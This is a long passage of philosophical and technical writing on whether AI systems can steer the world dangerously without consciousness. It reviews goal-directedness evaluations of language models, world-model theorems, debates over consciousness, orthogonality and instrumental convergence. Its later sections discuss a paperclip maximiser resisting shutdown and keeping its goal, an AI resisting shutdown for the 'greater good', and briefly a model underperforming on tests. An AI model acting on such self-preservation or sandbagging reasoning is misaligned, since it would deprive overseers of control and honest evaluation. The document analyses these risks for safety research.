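A low score on any of these measures may mean that a system is weak, not that it lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

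In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was all it had to do, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well throughout. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average and the best pair 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill should bring it to 17.3 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over a random pair out of a possible 2.3 cm, so it scores about 0.65.

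The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, although the method still applies.

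The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that cuts its measurements short may be making little effort, or it may have learned in training to finish quickly, which is another goal. The method also relies on models doing their best on the small tasks. A model that held back there would seem less able than it was, and its score on the large task would be too high. A high score also doesn't mean a system is dangerous. A weak system that uses all of its few abilities scores 1, while a far more capable one could score 0.5 and still steer more of the world.

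Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a setting very similar to the grid robot's. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Every move was optimal when there were no walls, but only 66.6% were in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not just repeating the same moves regardless of the layout.

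The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on its way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. An assessor who saw only the runs with a door would have had no reason to suspect that a useless key could distract the model.

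The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It got the contents of about 70 to 75% of the squares right and placed the model and the goal roughly correctly. On average, 58% of the model's bad moves would have been good ones if the grid had matched this reconstructed map. Many of its failures therefore came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence that the model uses the map is weaker. When the researchers altered its internal activity as if the model or the goal had moved, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

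### What steering requires inside a system

The blurred map raises the question of whether a system can steer well without any model of its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people usually quote as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret these fixed responses as a model, but the regulator may respond to every situation in the same way.

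The grid robot without a row sensor shows the weakness. It reaches row 3 every time by driving into the wall and coming back two squares, yet nothing inside it depends on which row it started from. Its programmer had to know about the wall, but the robot contains no model of the board in any useful sense.

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the state completely, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent accepts goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence, such as reaching column 2 and then column 9. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can see how it responds to different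 goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one move in ten. We ask it to attempt a certain move a hundred times, and its first action commits it to a bet that it will slip either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. It achieves its goal if it wins the bet. The best choice is "more than *k*" up to *k* = 9 and "at most *k*" from *k* = 10. The point at which the robot switches shows that it acts as if the slip rate were about 10%, and we can find this out without inspecting its internals.

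With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula puts the estimate within 4.5 percentage points of the true 10%. An agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an equally accurate model if it maintains that rate for goals of up to 901 steps. But the formula guarantees little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error at *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 can be almost five times the probability itself. A very competent agent might therefore treat such an event as impossible, and people trying to stop a machine could conceivably exploit this.

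An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. They also trained agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered a good model from them. The model's average error shrank as the agents handled longer goals.

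"Contains" here means only that the model can be worked out from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't show that the agent consults the model when planning. An enormous table listing the right move for every possible goal would count as containing the model. The grid robot with the small table doesn't have to contain one, because it pursues only one goal. A paperclip maximiser also has only one final goal, so the theorem covers it only if it can carry out a wide range of smaller tasks. It would presumably need that ability to mine a planet while people tried to stop it.

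In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose partly at random, and it has to do well only on average across a set of test goals. Suppose one side of a bet would succeed with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent that picks the worse side a fraction *w* of the time succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5*w*, which is lower than the best possible probability by a fraction 2*w*/3. If this shortfall is no more than 2%, the agent picks the worse side at most 3% of the time, so something in it must distinguish the better side from the worse.

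Nayebi's bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities is

*t*/√*n* + δ̄/*c* + a term of order 1/*n*,

where δ̄ is the average shortfall, and *t* and *c* depend on how lopsided a bet must be before the proof relies on it. If the 0.75 bet is the threshold, *t* is about 1.73 and *c* about 0.67. With an average shortfall of 2% and *n* = 10,000, the bound is about 4.7 percentage points. Longer goals reduce the first term but leave 3 points from the second, because an agent that does well on average may still be ignorant of a few transitions.

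Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, a case Richens and colleagues left open. Each transition probability can no longer be worked out from such an agent's choices, but the agent's memory must distinguish between any histories that call for clearly different bets. Suppose a lamp briefly shows the robot whether the mark is in column 1 or column 10, and the robot may move only after the lamp has gone out. To set off in the right direction every time, the robot must remember which column the lamp showed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

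### Measures that leave experience out

These definitions and theorems refer to states, actions, probabilities and rankings of outcomes, and none mentions experience. Flint sets aside whether a tree needs an intention to grow towards its full size. Nayebi comes closest to discussing feelings, by showing that agents facing a mixture of conditions need lasting internal variables "resembling functional primitives of emotion". In the grid robot, this could be a register that switches to "slippery" after several failed moves and makes the robot check its position more often. The register would do part of what caution does in an animal, whether or not the robot felt anything.

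An assessor can therefore measure how well a machine steers its surroundings without first deciding whether it is conscious. The theorems also apply to any non-conscious machine that meets their assumptions. This doesn't show that a non-conscious machine could meet them or steer well, because either might require consciousness.

A ball, a thermostat and the grid robot all steer to some degree, and no one supposes that they feel anything. The theorems don't refute the claim that steering a whole planet against clever opponents takes conscious experience, but they make it harder to defend. The model they require is a set of probabilities for what follows each action, and it is hard to see why a machine without conscious experience could not learn them.

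## Checking which abilities might need consciousness

Anyone who thinks that steering the world requires conscious experience has to name an ability that a machine would lack without it. The philosopher John Searle named motivation in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* for The New York Review of Books. He told readers not to worry about computers rising up and killing us all by themselves.

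### Searle and the missing malice

*Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's reason, which was that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies aircraft or wins at chess is conscious. He thought a malicious superintelligence was different, because the worry makes sense only if the malice is real, and real malice requires consciousness.

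Hibbard replies that Searle is mistaken, because a machine's danger depends on what it does. A driverless car can kill someone without wanting to, which is why Google put so much work into making its cars safe. Searle's argument fits the paperclip maximiser even less well, since Bostrom never gave it malice. It would get rid of people because they were in the way of its factories.

Searle also made a concession, which The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise, but thought it unrealistic that machines would set out to destroy us on their own, from their own beliefs and desires. Yet once the robots are running, their programmer's death would not save anybody. "On their own" can mean that nobody told the machines to do this particular thing,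 or that the motive belongs to them in the thick sense. Bostrom's team asked for paperclips and nobody asked for the destruction of the earth, so the machine acts on its own in the first meaning, which is enough to endanger people.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists "AI can't be conscious" among the common reasons for dismissing the danger. He replies briefly that the risk doesn't depend on machines having qualia, the felt qualities of experience. This answer deals with Searle's point about malice, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a particular dangerous ability depends on experience.

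Floridi replied to the review in the same magazine. He agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think or know, and called them no cleverer than a toaster. He thought the pressing problem is what they can achieve in a world that people have rebuilt to suit them. The grid robot without a row sensor reaches row 3 because someone put up a wall, and similarly a program can move money because people put their bank accounts online. Searle answered that all information depends on conscious minds, whether it exists as conscious thought or in a derivative form in books, computers and temperature gauges. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C whether or not anyone reads its gauge.

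Searle did not rule out artificial brains. In passages quoted by New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), he compares them with artificial hearts. An artificial heart needs no muscle tissue, but it has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. Likewise, he argues, an artificial brain would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, including the power to produce consciousness. Ned O'Gorman objects in The Hedgehog Review that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does, and asks whether it can skip a beat in terror. A patient who needs a pump can do without that. A machine that outwits people would have to duplicate whichever of the brain's powers are needed for outwitting them, and the comparison with hearts gives no reason to think that consciousness is one of those powers.

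### Beliefs and desires that nobody feels

Searle's claim that machines have no beliefs or desires still matters to whether they act in the sense that people do. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that this kind of action doesn't require experience. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and takes her passport to Zurich without ever thinking about that belief. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but this desire need not feel like anything. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but having the intention to raise it doesn't feel like anything.

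Semler adds that the leading theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, and none of these requires experience. Some theories do tie desire to pleasure, but she objects that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire, because a cause is separate from its effect.

A weakness of her examples is that Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious, which Searle could use against her. In a 1995 book that New Savanna also quotes, he calls it incoherent to suppose that someone unconsciously follows a rule that could never become conscious. Kaitlyn can call her belief about Switzerland to mind, but a non-conscious machine never could. If Searle is right, the machine has no beliefs. But a travel program that lists Switzerland as a foreign country and reminds Kaitlyn to pack her passport still gets her across the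 border. Whether the machine has beliefs may decide whether it can be responsible for what it does, which is what Semler cares about, but it doesn't change what the machine can do.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems are agents at all, because the systems pursue objectives set in advance by people and don't adapt to new conditions as they go. They compare these systems with a bacterium that keeps adjusting its course towards food and away from harm, which they do count as an agent. They also say that current AI systems can't critically revise their own values.

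The claim about adaptation is the one that matters for danger, and it can be tested. A language model's stored parameters usually stay fixed after training, but a model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else has adapted within the task. Formosa and colleagues accept that basic agency need not involve consciousness, since bacteria seem to manage without it, and they leave open that future machines could have basic agency in the same way. Evolution set the bacteria's objective in advance, so a preset objective doesn't rule out basic agency. Nor does it make a machine safe, since Bostrom was worried about machines that pursue a fixed objective and can't question it.

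### What binding does, and what it feels like

David Pearce, the philosopher who thinks that quantum effects unify a waking brain's experience, names a different ability, which is binding separate features into one object. The binding problem is to explain how a person sees one red ball rolling when separate parts of the brain respond to its colour, edges and motion. Pearce (2010), in *Quantum computing*, predicted that robots with a classical architecture, which doesn't use quantum superposition, would never be able to efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding. Vinding, in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, summarises the reasoning about minds in four steps, which Pearce accepted.

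1. Each of us has a unified experience.
2. An experience is a physical state under another description, not something added to it.
3. A unified experience must therefore be a unified physical state.
4. Only quantum coherent states are unified in the required way.

The bits in a digital computer have to stay separate or the program won't run, so Pearce concludes that a computer contains at most disconnected specks of experience.

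To show that binding is useful, he points to people who have lost part of it. Someone with simultanagnosia can experience only one object at a time, and someone with akinetopsia can't see motion. He thinks an animal with no binding at all would risk starving or being eaten. These patients have certainly lost something useful, but binding can mean either combining information about an object or having a unified experience of it. The patients have lost some of both, so we can't tell from their difficulties which one they needed.

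The grid robot faces a small version of the first problem. Suppose it has two column numbers, 5 and 8, and two row numbers, 3 and 6, but no record of which belong to the robot and which to the mark. There are four possible arrangements, and each requires the robot to move in a different diagonal direction. The robot solves the problem by keeping each number in its own register. With ten objects, each of a different colour and shape, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the colours with the shapes, but a table with ten rows is enough to record the right one. These examples show that combining the information takes little memory. They don't explain how experience becomes unified, and Pearce may be right that no table could do that.

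Driverless cars are also a hard test of Pearce's prediction. Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried members of the public in them since 2020. The cars have to track which shape is moving in which direction and at what speed. Pearce could still call this inefficient, since a brain runs on about 20 watts, and he told Vinding that engineers can work around the inability to bind. But if the workarounds are good enough, a machine can do the task without binding. By the time of his conference slides, *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, Pearce (2026) expected "quasi-superintelligences" without minds to arrive soon. He also asked his audience to believe his account of binding only if an experiment confirms it.

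Pearce's narrower claim is harder to answer. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he argues that a system without conscious experience couldn't understand pleasure, pain or what an unfamiliar state of mind is like, and therefore wouldn't have general intelligence. Vinding argues similarly that it couldn't surpass people in ethics or the science of consciousness, because it wouldn't know what the words in those fields refer to.

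If they are right, the machine would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires it to outdo people in practically every field. To outmanoeuvre people, though, it would have to predict what they do when they are in pain, which doesn't require having felt the same pain. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows that a patient with one will ask for morphine, and a machine could learn such things from written accounts. Its predictions would be weakest where no accounts exist, such as for a drug with effects nobody has felt before, but it could then run a trial, as drug companies do.

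### What people can do without awareness

Experiments on people give better evidence than definitions do. Most signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the primary visual area, and damage there makes people blind in part or all of their field of view. Some of them can still respond correctly to things they say they can't see, which the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz called blindsight. Two strokes destroyed this area on both sides of the brain in a patient known as TN. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues put boxes and other objects in a corridor and asked him to walk down it without his stick. He went round all of them, although he could not consciously see any.

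TN's walk shows that accurate steering doesn't always need conscious sight, but results from another patient, GY, suggest that people without it may not bet well on what they detect. Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2007) asked GY whether a pattern had appeared in the blind part of his visual field and had him bet on each answer. He was right in about 70% of 200 trials, but placed the higher bet on only about half of his correct answers. Someone who is right that often would make the most money by betting high every time. The information that produced GY's answers seems not to have reached the process that set his bets.

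The philosopher Ian Phillips disputes that these patients see without experience. He argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, which patients hesitate to call seeing. If he is right, the cases are weaker evidence that an ability can exist without experience, but they are still evidence that very poor experience is enough for it.

In studies of healthy people, researchers hide the stimulus instead. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (1998) flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between strings of letters, so that people didn't notice it, and then showed a visible number. People pressed a button to say whether the visible number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. Later experiments suggest that part of this effect comes from learned links between particular numbers and buttons, so the effect doesn't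 prove that people worked out the hidden number's size.

For now, the evidence for harder unconscious thinking, such as reasoning in several steps, is much weaker than the evidence for simple unconscious effects. Asael Sklar and colleagues (2012) showed people a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 in one eye and rapidly changing patterns in the other, which kept them from noticing the sum. People then read out a visible number slightly faster if it was the answer. This worked for subtraction but not for addition, which was already odd. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed the data and found the result was not robust. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce a companion finding that people detect odd phrases without awareness.

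Some kinds of learning also seem linked to awareness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed looking for a cluster of them in animals, including rapid reversal learning and trace conditioning, in which a signal ends before the event it predicts. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played people a sound and then blew a puff of air at one eye. When the sound and the puff overlapped, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection. When there was a gap of half a second or more, only those who could later describe the connection learned to blink in time. But Anat Arzi and colleagues (2012) taught sleeping people to sniff in response to tones that had been followed, after a gap, by pleasant or unpleasant smells, and the sleepers knew nothing about it when they woke.

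In reversal learning, a cue that used to mean one thing starts to mean the opposite. Eoin Travers and colleagues (2018) used visual cues that predicted where a target would appear. Both visible and hidden cues affected how quickly people responded. When the relation between cue and target suddenly reversed, people adapted only if they could see the cues.

### Why brains are a poor guide to machines

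These learning tasks are easy to build into a machine. Trace conditioning needs a timer that keeps a record of the sound across the gap. For reversal learning, suppose a lamp shows the grid robot which side of the board the mark is on, and is right nine times out of ten. The robot follows the lamp, but reverses its rule after two misleading signals in a row. If someone swaps the lamp's wires, the robot reverses its rule after 2.3 signals on average. If the wires are left alone, it does so by mistake only about once in 110 signals, and soon switches back. The method takes two bits of memory, one for the current rule and one for whether the last signal was misleading.

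There are a few reasons why people might need awareness for something a robot can do with two bits. A hidden number produces weak, brief activity in the brain, so people may fail to learn from it because the signal is too faint, not because they don't experience it. A computer can use a number that arrived for 43 milliseconds as well as any other. Evolution may also have built flexible learning on the same brain mechanism that produces experience, although another mechanism would have worked just as well.

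Evidence of unconscious abilities in people is no better a guide to what machines can do. TN avoided boxes without experiencing them, but he was awake, heard the instructions, felt the floor and presumably knew why he was walking. His conscious mind may have supplied the goal while his damaged vision guided him around the boxes. Blindsight therefore doesn't show that a wholly non-conscious machine could run a campaign against people, nor do the learning experiments rule it out. It is safer to test the machine on the task itself, provided the test lasts as long and involves the same kinds of opponents as the real danger would.

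### What each theory of consciousness would lead us to expect

When a stimulus is hidden from people, much of what they lose is what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action. A machine that plans against opponents needs information to be available in this way. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, thinks that most recent AI systems trivially have something like access consciousness, because the results of some computations feed into others. Theories disagree about whether access, or some richer arrangement of it, is enough for experience.

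| Experience depends on | Theory | Could a very capable planner lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting selected information throughout the system | Global workspace | Not if planning at that level needs such a broadcast |
| Representing one's own mental states | Higher-order thought | Not if planning at that level needs those representations |
| Knowing how one's actions change one's sensations | Sensorimotor contingency | Yes, if it can plan without learning this |
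| Being a living organism | Biological naturalism | Yes |
| Physical integration | Integrated information theory | Yes, on ordinary chips |

Supporters of the first three theories can hold that the right computation is enough for experience. On that view, if a machine needs that computation to plan beyond a certain level, any paperclip maximiser above that level is conscious. But a machine might not need it. A chess program and a grandmaster can choose the same move by very different methods, and a theory that ties experience to one method doesn't apply to a machine that uses another.

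Even if Chalmers's fading qualia argument works, it closes this gap only for machines that copy a conscious brain's organisation. Few AI systems do that, and making paperclips doesn't require it. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on behaving as before, so if their experience faded along the way, they would insist that they saw bright red while experiencing something much duller. Chalmers finds that implausible and concludes that the experience would stay. According to Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the argument is meant to rule out functional duplicates that differ in whether they are conscious at all.

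The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who defends biological naturalism, thinks consciousness depends on what living things do to stay alive, such as regulating their bodies and metabolism. He thinks people expect clever machines to be conscious because consciousness and intelligence occur together in humans. On both his view and integrated information theory, we should expect better software on ordinary chips to produce ability without experience.

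### Opinion on present models

VanRullen doubts that current language models are conscious, for a reason that even a functionalist could accept. He thinks experience requires grounding, which means that a system has learned how its symbols relate to what it senses and does, and that language models lack it. People know chocolate from its smell, its taste and memories of a grandmother's kitchen, while a language model knows the word mainly from the other words that appear near it in text. He calls both claims reasonable but unproven, and the second is harder to assess for models that also process images or control robots. He adds that grounding may not be necessary for thought or intelligence, so a model without it could still be very capable.

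According to VanRullen, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has no doubt that current language models are conscious. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a finding about a global workspace in language models, meaning a place where a model gathers information and makes it available to its other parts. Researchers dispute what the finding shows. Even if they agreed that a model had a workspace, this would be evidence of experience only for people who accept workspace theory, though everyone else could still treat it as evidence about ability, since a workspace should help a model plan.

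McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, doubts that better tests will settle whether an AI is conscious. Different theories give different markers of consciousness, and it is unclear whether markers found in humans also indicate consciousness in a machine. He traces these problems to the "hard problem", the difficulty of explaining why any physical process comes with experience. He suggests asking what a system's states would be like if it were conscious. For example, sharks have only one type of cone cell and can't distinguish colours, so we can tell they have no colour experience without knowing whether they have any experience at all.

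Estimates of the chance that AI is or will become conscious vary widely. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the day were conscious at under 10%, and the chance that conscious successors would exist within a decade at 25% or more. In 2025 Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, put the chance for current systems at about 15%. In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers, whose median estimates were 1% that AI with subjective experience already existed, 25% that it would exist by 2034 and 70% that it would by 2100. None of these figures comes from a working test for consciousness, so they are better read as a record of how divided opinion is.

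### When consciousness would change the danger

VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales and argues that, to a first approximation, the risk to humanity rises only with intelligence. On this view, making a weak AI system conscious without changing its abilities wouldn't make it more dangerous. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a program that will destroy humanity when it runs. Learning that the program also creates consciousness wouldn't change that prediction.

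He then describes two ways consciousness could still matter. It might lower the risk, because empathy seems to require consciousness, and a machine with empathy might be less willing to hurt people. He claims only that this is possible, and notes the objection that conscious humans built nuclear weapons and caused global warming. Consciousness could also add to the danger if people refused to recognise it and mistreated the machine.

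Alternatively, some advanced abilities might be impossible without consciousness, or without the algorithms that produce it. VanRullen calls this "conscious supremacy", a phrase he adapts from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi. His candidates include general reasoning, forming concepts and monitoring one's own thinking. Developers competing to make more capable systems would then end up building in consciousness, perhaps without realising it, because they could not progress past a certain point otherwise. The most dangerous machines would be conscious. If empathy also made every conscious machine kind, people would have nothing to fear, but VanRullen dismisses that combination as probably wishful thinking.

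If an ability might require consciousness, an assessor should modestly lower her estimate of the chance that a system she believes lacks consciousness has that ability. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that outmanoeuvring people over several years requires consciousness, and is certain that a given system isn't conscious. If she would otherwise have given the system a 10% chance of being able to do it, she should now give it 8%. If she instead thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is conscious, and treats the two questions as independent, the figure is 8.2%. Once a system has demonstrated the ability, she should no longer lower her estimate for this reason, because either the ability doesn't require consciousness or the system is conscious.

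## Judging whether the goal would last and what the system would seek

A machine able to outmanoeuvre people might never do so if its goal gave it no reason to, or if it dropped a harmful goal as it learned more. But a system intelligent enough to dismantle planets might still pursue a goal that people consider trivial, such as making paperclips.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we shouldn't count on that, because more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any end, just as the grid robot with a map finds its way equally well to whichever square is marked.

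An opponent could object that intelligence brings true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would change what the machine pursues. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate action, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

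The thesis has limits, most of which Bostrom points out. A very simple system can't hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open whether some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom only needs it to be possible for such a man to be an excellent planner.

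The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination may still be rare. Developers choose what to train a system for, so the goals of real systems won't be a random sample of the possible goals. An assessor can conclude that intelligence doesn't guarantee a harmless goal, but needs other evidence to determine which goal a machine has.

### Would discovering pain change the goal?

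David Pearce thinks that learning what pleasure and pain are like would change any system's goal. In a debate with Yudkowsky on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, he imagined a non-conscious paperclip maximiser that somehow discovers consciousness by accident and learns this. He could not see how its goal would survive, and thought it might trade all its paperclips for more bliss. In his view, anyone who isn't disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. He added that an ideally rational agent would not arbitrarily put a weak preference ahead of a stronger one, whoever had the stronger one.

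Yudkowsky answered that the machine has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and takes whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It uses the same rule to decide whether to change itself. It could predict everything people do because of pain, including what they write about how impossible pain is to describe, without feeling any pain or having a reason to prevent it. To Yudkowsky, knowing something means being able to narrow down what the world is like, and by that standard the machine would have nothing left to learn. He added that if understanding a feeling meant being moved by it, as Pearce argued, Pearce could not understand a conscious paperclip maximiser without starting to make paperclips himself.

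We can give the grid robot a similar piece of knowledge. Suppose a mouse is asleep at column 4, row 6, and the robot's map records that driving over the mouse would make it squeal. The robot starts at column 1, row 10, and chooses at random among the 3,432 shortest routes to the mark. Of these, 1,225 cross the mouse's square, so the robot runs over the mouse about 36% of the time and correctly predicts the squeal every time. If an engineer made each squeal count even slightly against a route, the robot would always take one of the other 2,207, which are just as short. This would change how the robot ranks routes without adding any facts to its map.

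One participant in the debate objected that predicting how someone reacts to pain is not the same as knowing that it hurts. Another pointed out that a detailed enough simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer, in which case part of the maximiser would feel pain. A third replied that this would make no difference to what the machine did unless that part controlled its plans or motors, just as painting "suffering is wrong" on a thrown rock doesn't change the rock's path.

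Pearce and Yudkowsky disagree about whether understanding what suffering is like must motivate whoever understands it. Some evidence suggests that feeling and motivation can occur separately. Pearce himself mentions that drugs acting on different systems in the brain can produce bliss without desire, or desire without pleasure. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it. Pearce could answer that these people have lost the part of pain that he means by suffering.

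Even if he is right, his argument doesn't apply to a machine that stays non-conscious, because he also holds that a system without experience can't understand suffering. The machine might become conscious by accident, perhaps through its simulations. But it would make itself conscious on purpose only if it predicted that this would lead to more paperclips. If it predicted that consciousness would make it stop pursuing paperclips, it would have a reason to stay non-conscious.

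### From paperclips to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a more hopeful argument that doesn't require the machine to feel anything. He starts with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. A definition would have to settle whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, and clips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. Programmers could not settle every such case in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

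Petersen argues that a machine could correct its own goal by using coherence as the standard, because coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal that both required and forbade paperclips under 20 nanometres would be incoherent, and the machine would have to repair it. This is his reply to the objection that such correction is impossible, because any standard the machine used was presumably its real goal all along, and without a standard the change would be arbitrary.

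He then extends coherence from one machine to everybody in three steps.

1. A coherent plan needs the cooperation of the machine's future selves. Because engineers can copy and split software, there is no sharp line between a later version of the machine and a separate machine that continues its project.
2. The same applies looking backwards. The designers began the project, so what they wanted helps to determine the machine's goal, and they wanted clips that hold paper.
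3. The designers' goals grew out of other people's in the same way. The machine therefore ends up looking for a policy that fits everyone's goals together, which Petersen considers very close to ethical reasoning.

The second step is the weakest, because a machine can find out what its designers wanted without adopting that goal. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led their ancestors to have children, yet many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals.

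Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would give the same figure. He also concedes that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. The grid robot has a goal of this kind, since a column and a row are enough to specify it.

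### A machine that believes it feels nothing

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues that a lack of consciousness could make a machine safer. He wants engineers to build systems to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply, for instance by making them more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output. A system that knew it was built this way would have good grounds to believe it wasn't conscious. Hoel thinks it would then have no moral reason of its own to resist being switched off or altered. It also couldn't use its own welfare to justify seeking power, or conclude that AI's interests outweigh humanity's.

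In a footnote, Hoel accepts that such a system might still resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, such as the greater good. This exception is large, because a system that managed a city's hospitals could believe both that it felt nothing and that patients would die if anyone turned it off.

The paperclip maximiser fits the exception even better. Suppose the value a machine places on staying switched on is *S* + *P*, where *S* is the value of survival for its own sake and *P* is the value of what it could achieve by surviving. Hoel's proposal would reduce *S* to zero, but the maximiser's *S* is already zero, and its *P* comes entirely from the paperclips it expects to make. Proof that it was not conscious would not change how many it expected to make.

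The proposal could make more difference to language models, which learn from text by people who fear death and resent mistreatment. If a model resisted shutdown because it was repeating those people's reasons, a well-founded belief that the reasons didn't apply to it might reduce its resistance. Hoel suggests testing this by moving models to the new designs and observing how their behaviour changes. He grants that deception and other safety problems would remain. He also reports a study of three families of small models that found no sign that any of them believed it was conscious. If larger models are similar, they may have little belief in their own consciousness to remove.

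### Why many goals favour keeping the goal

The maximiser's reason to survive is one case of a general pattern. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom develops the idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People file their tax returns without feeling an urge to, for example, because filing prevents trouble with almost everything else they want to do. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he lists are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

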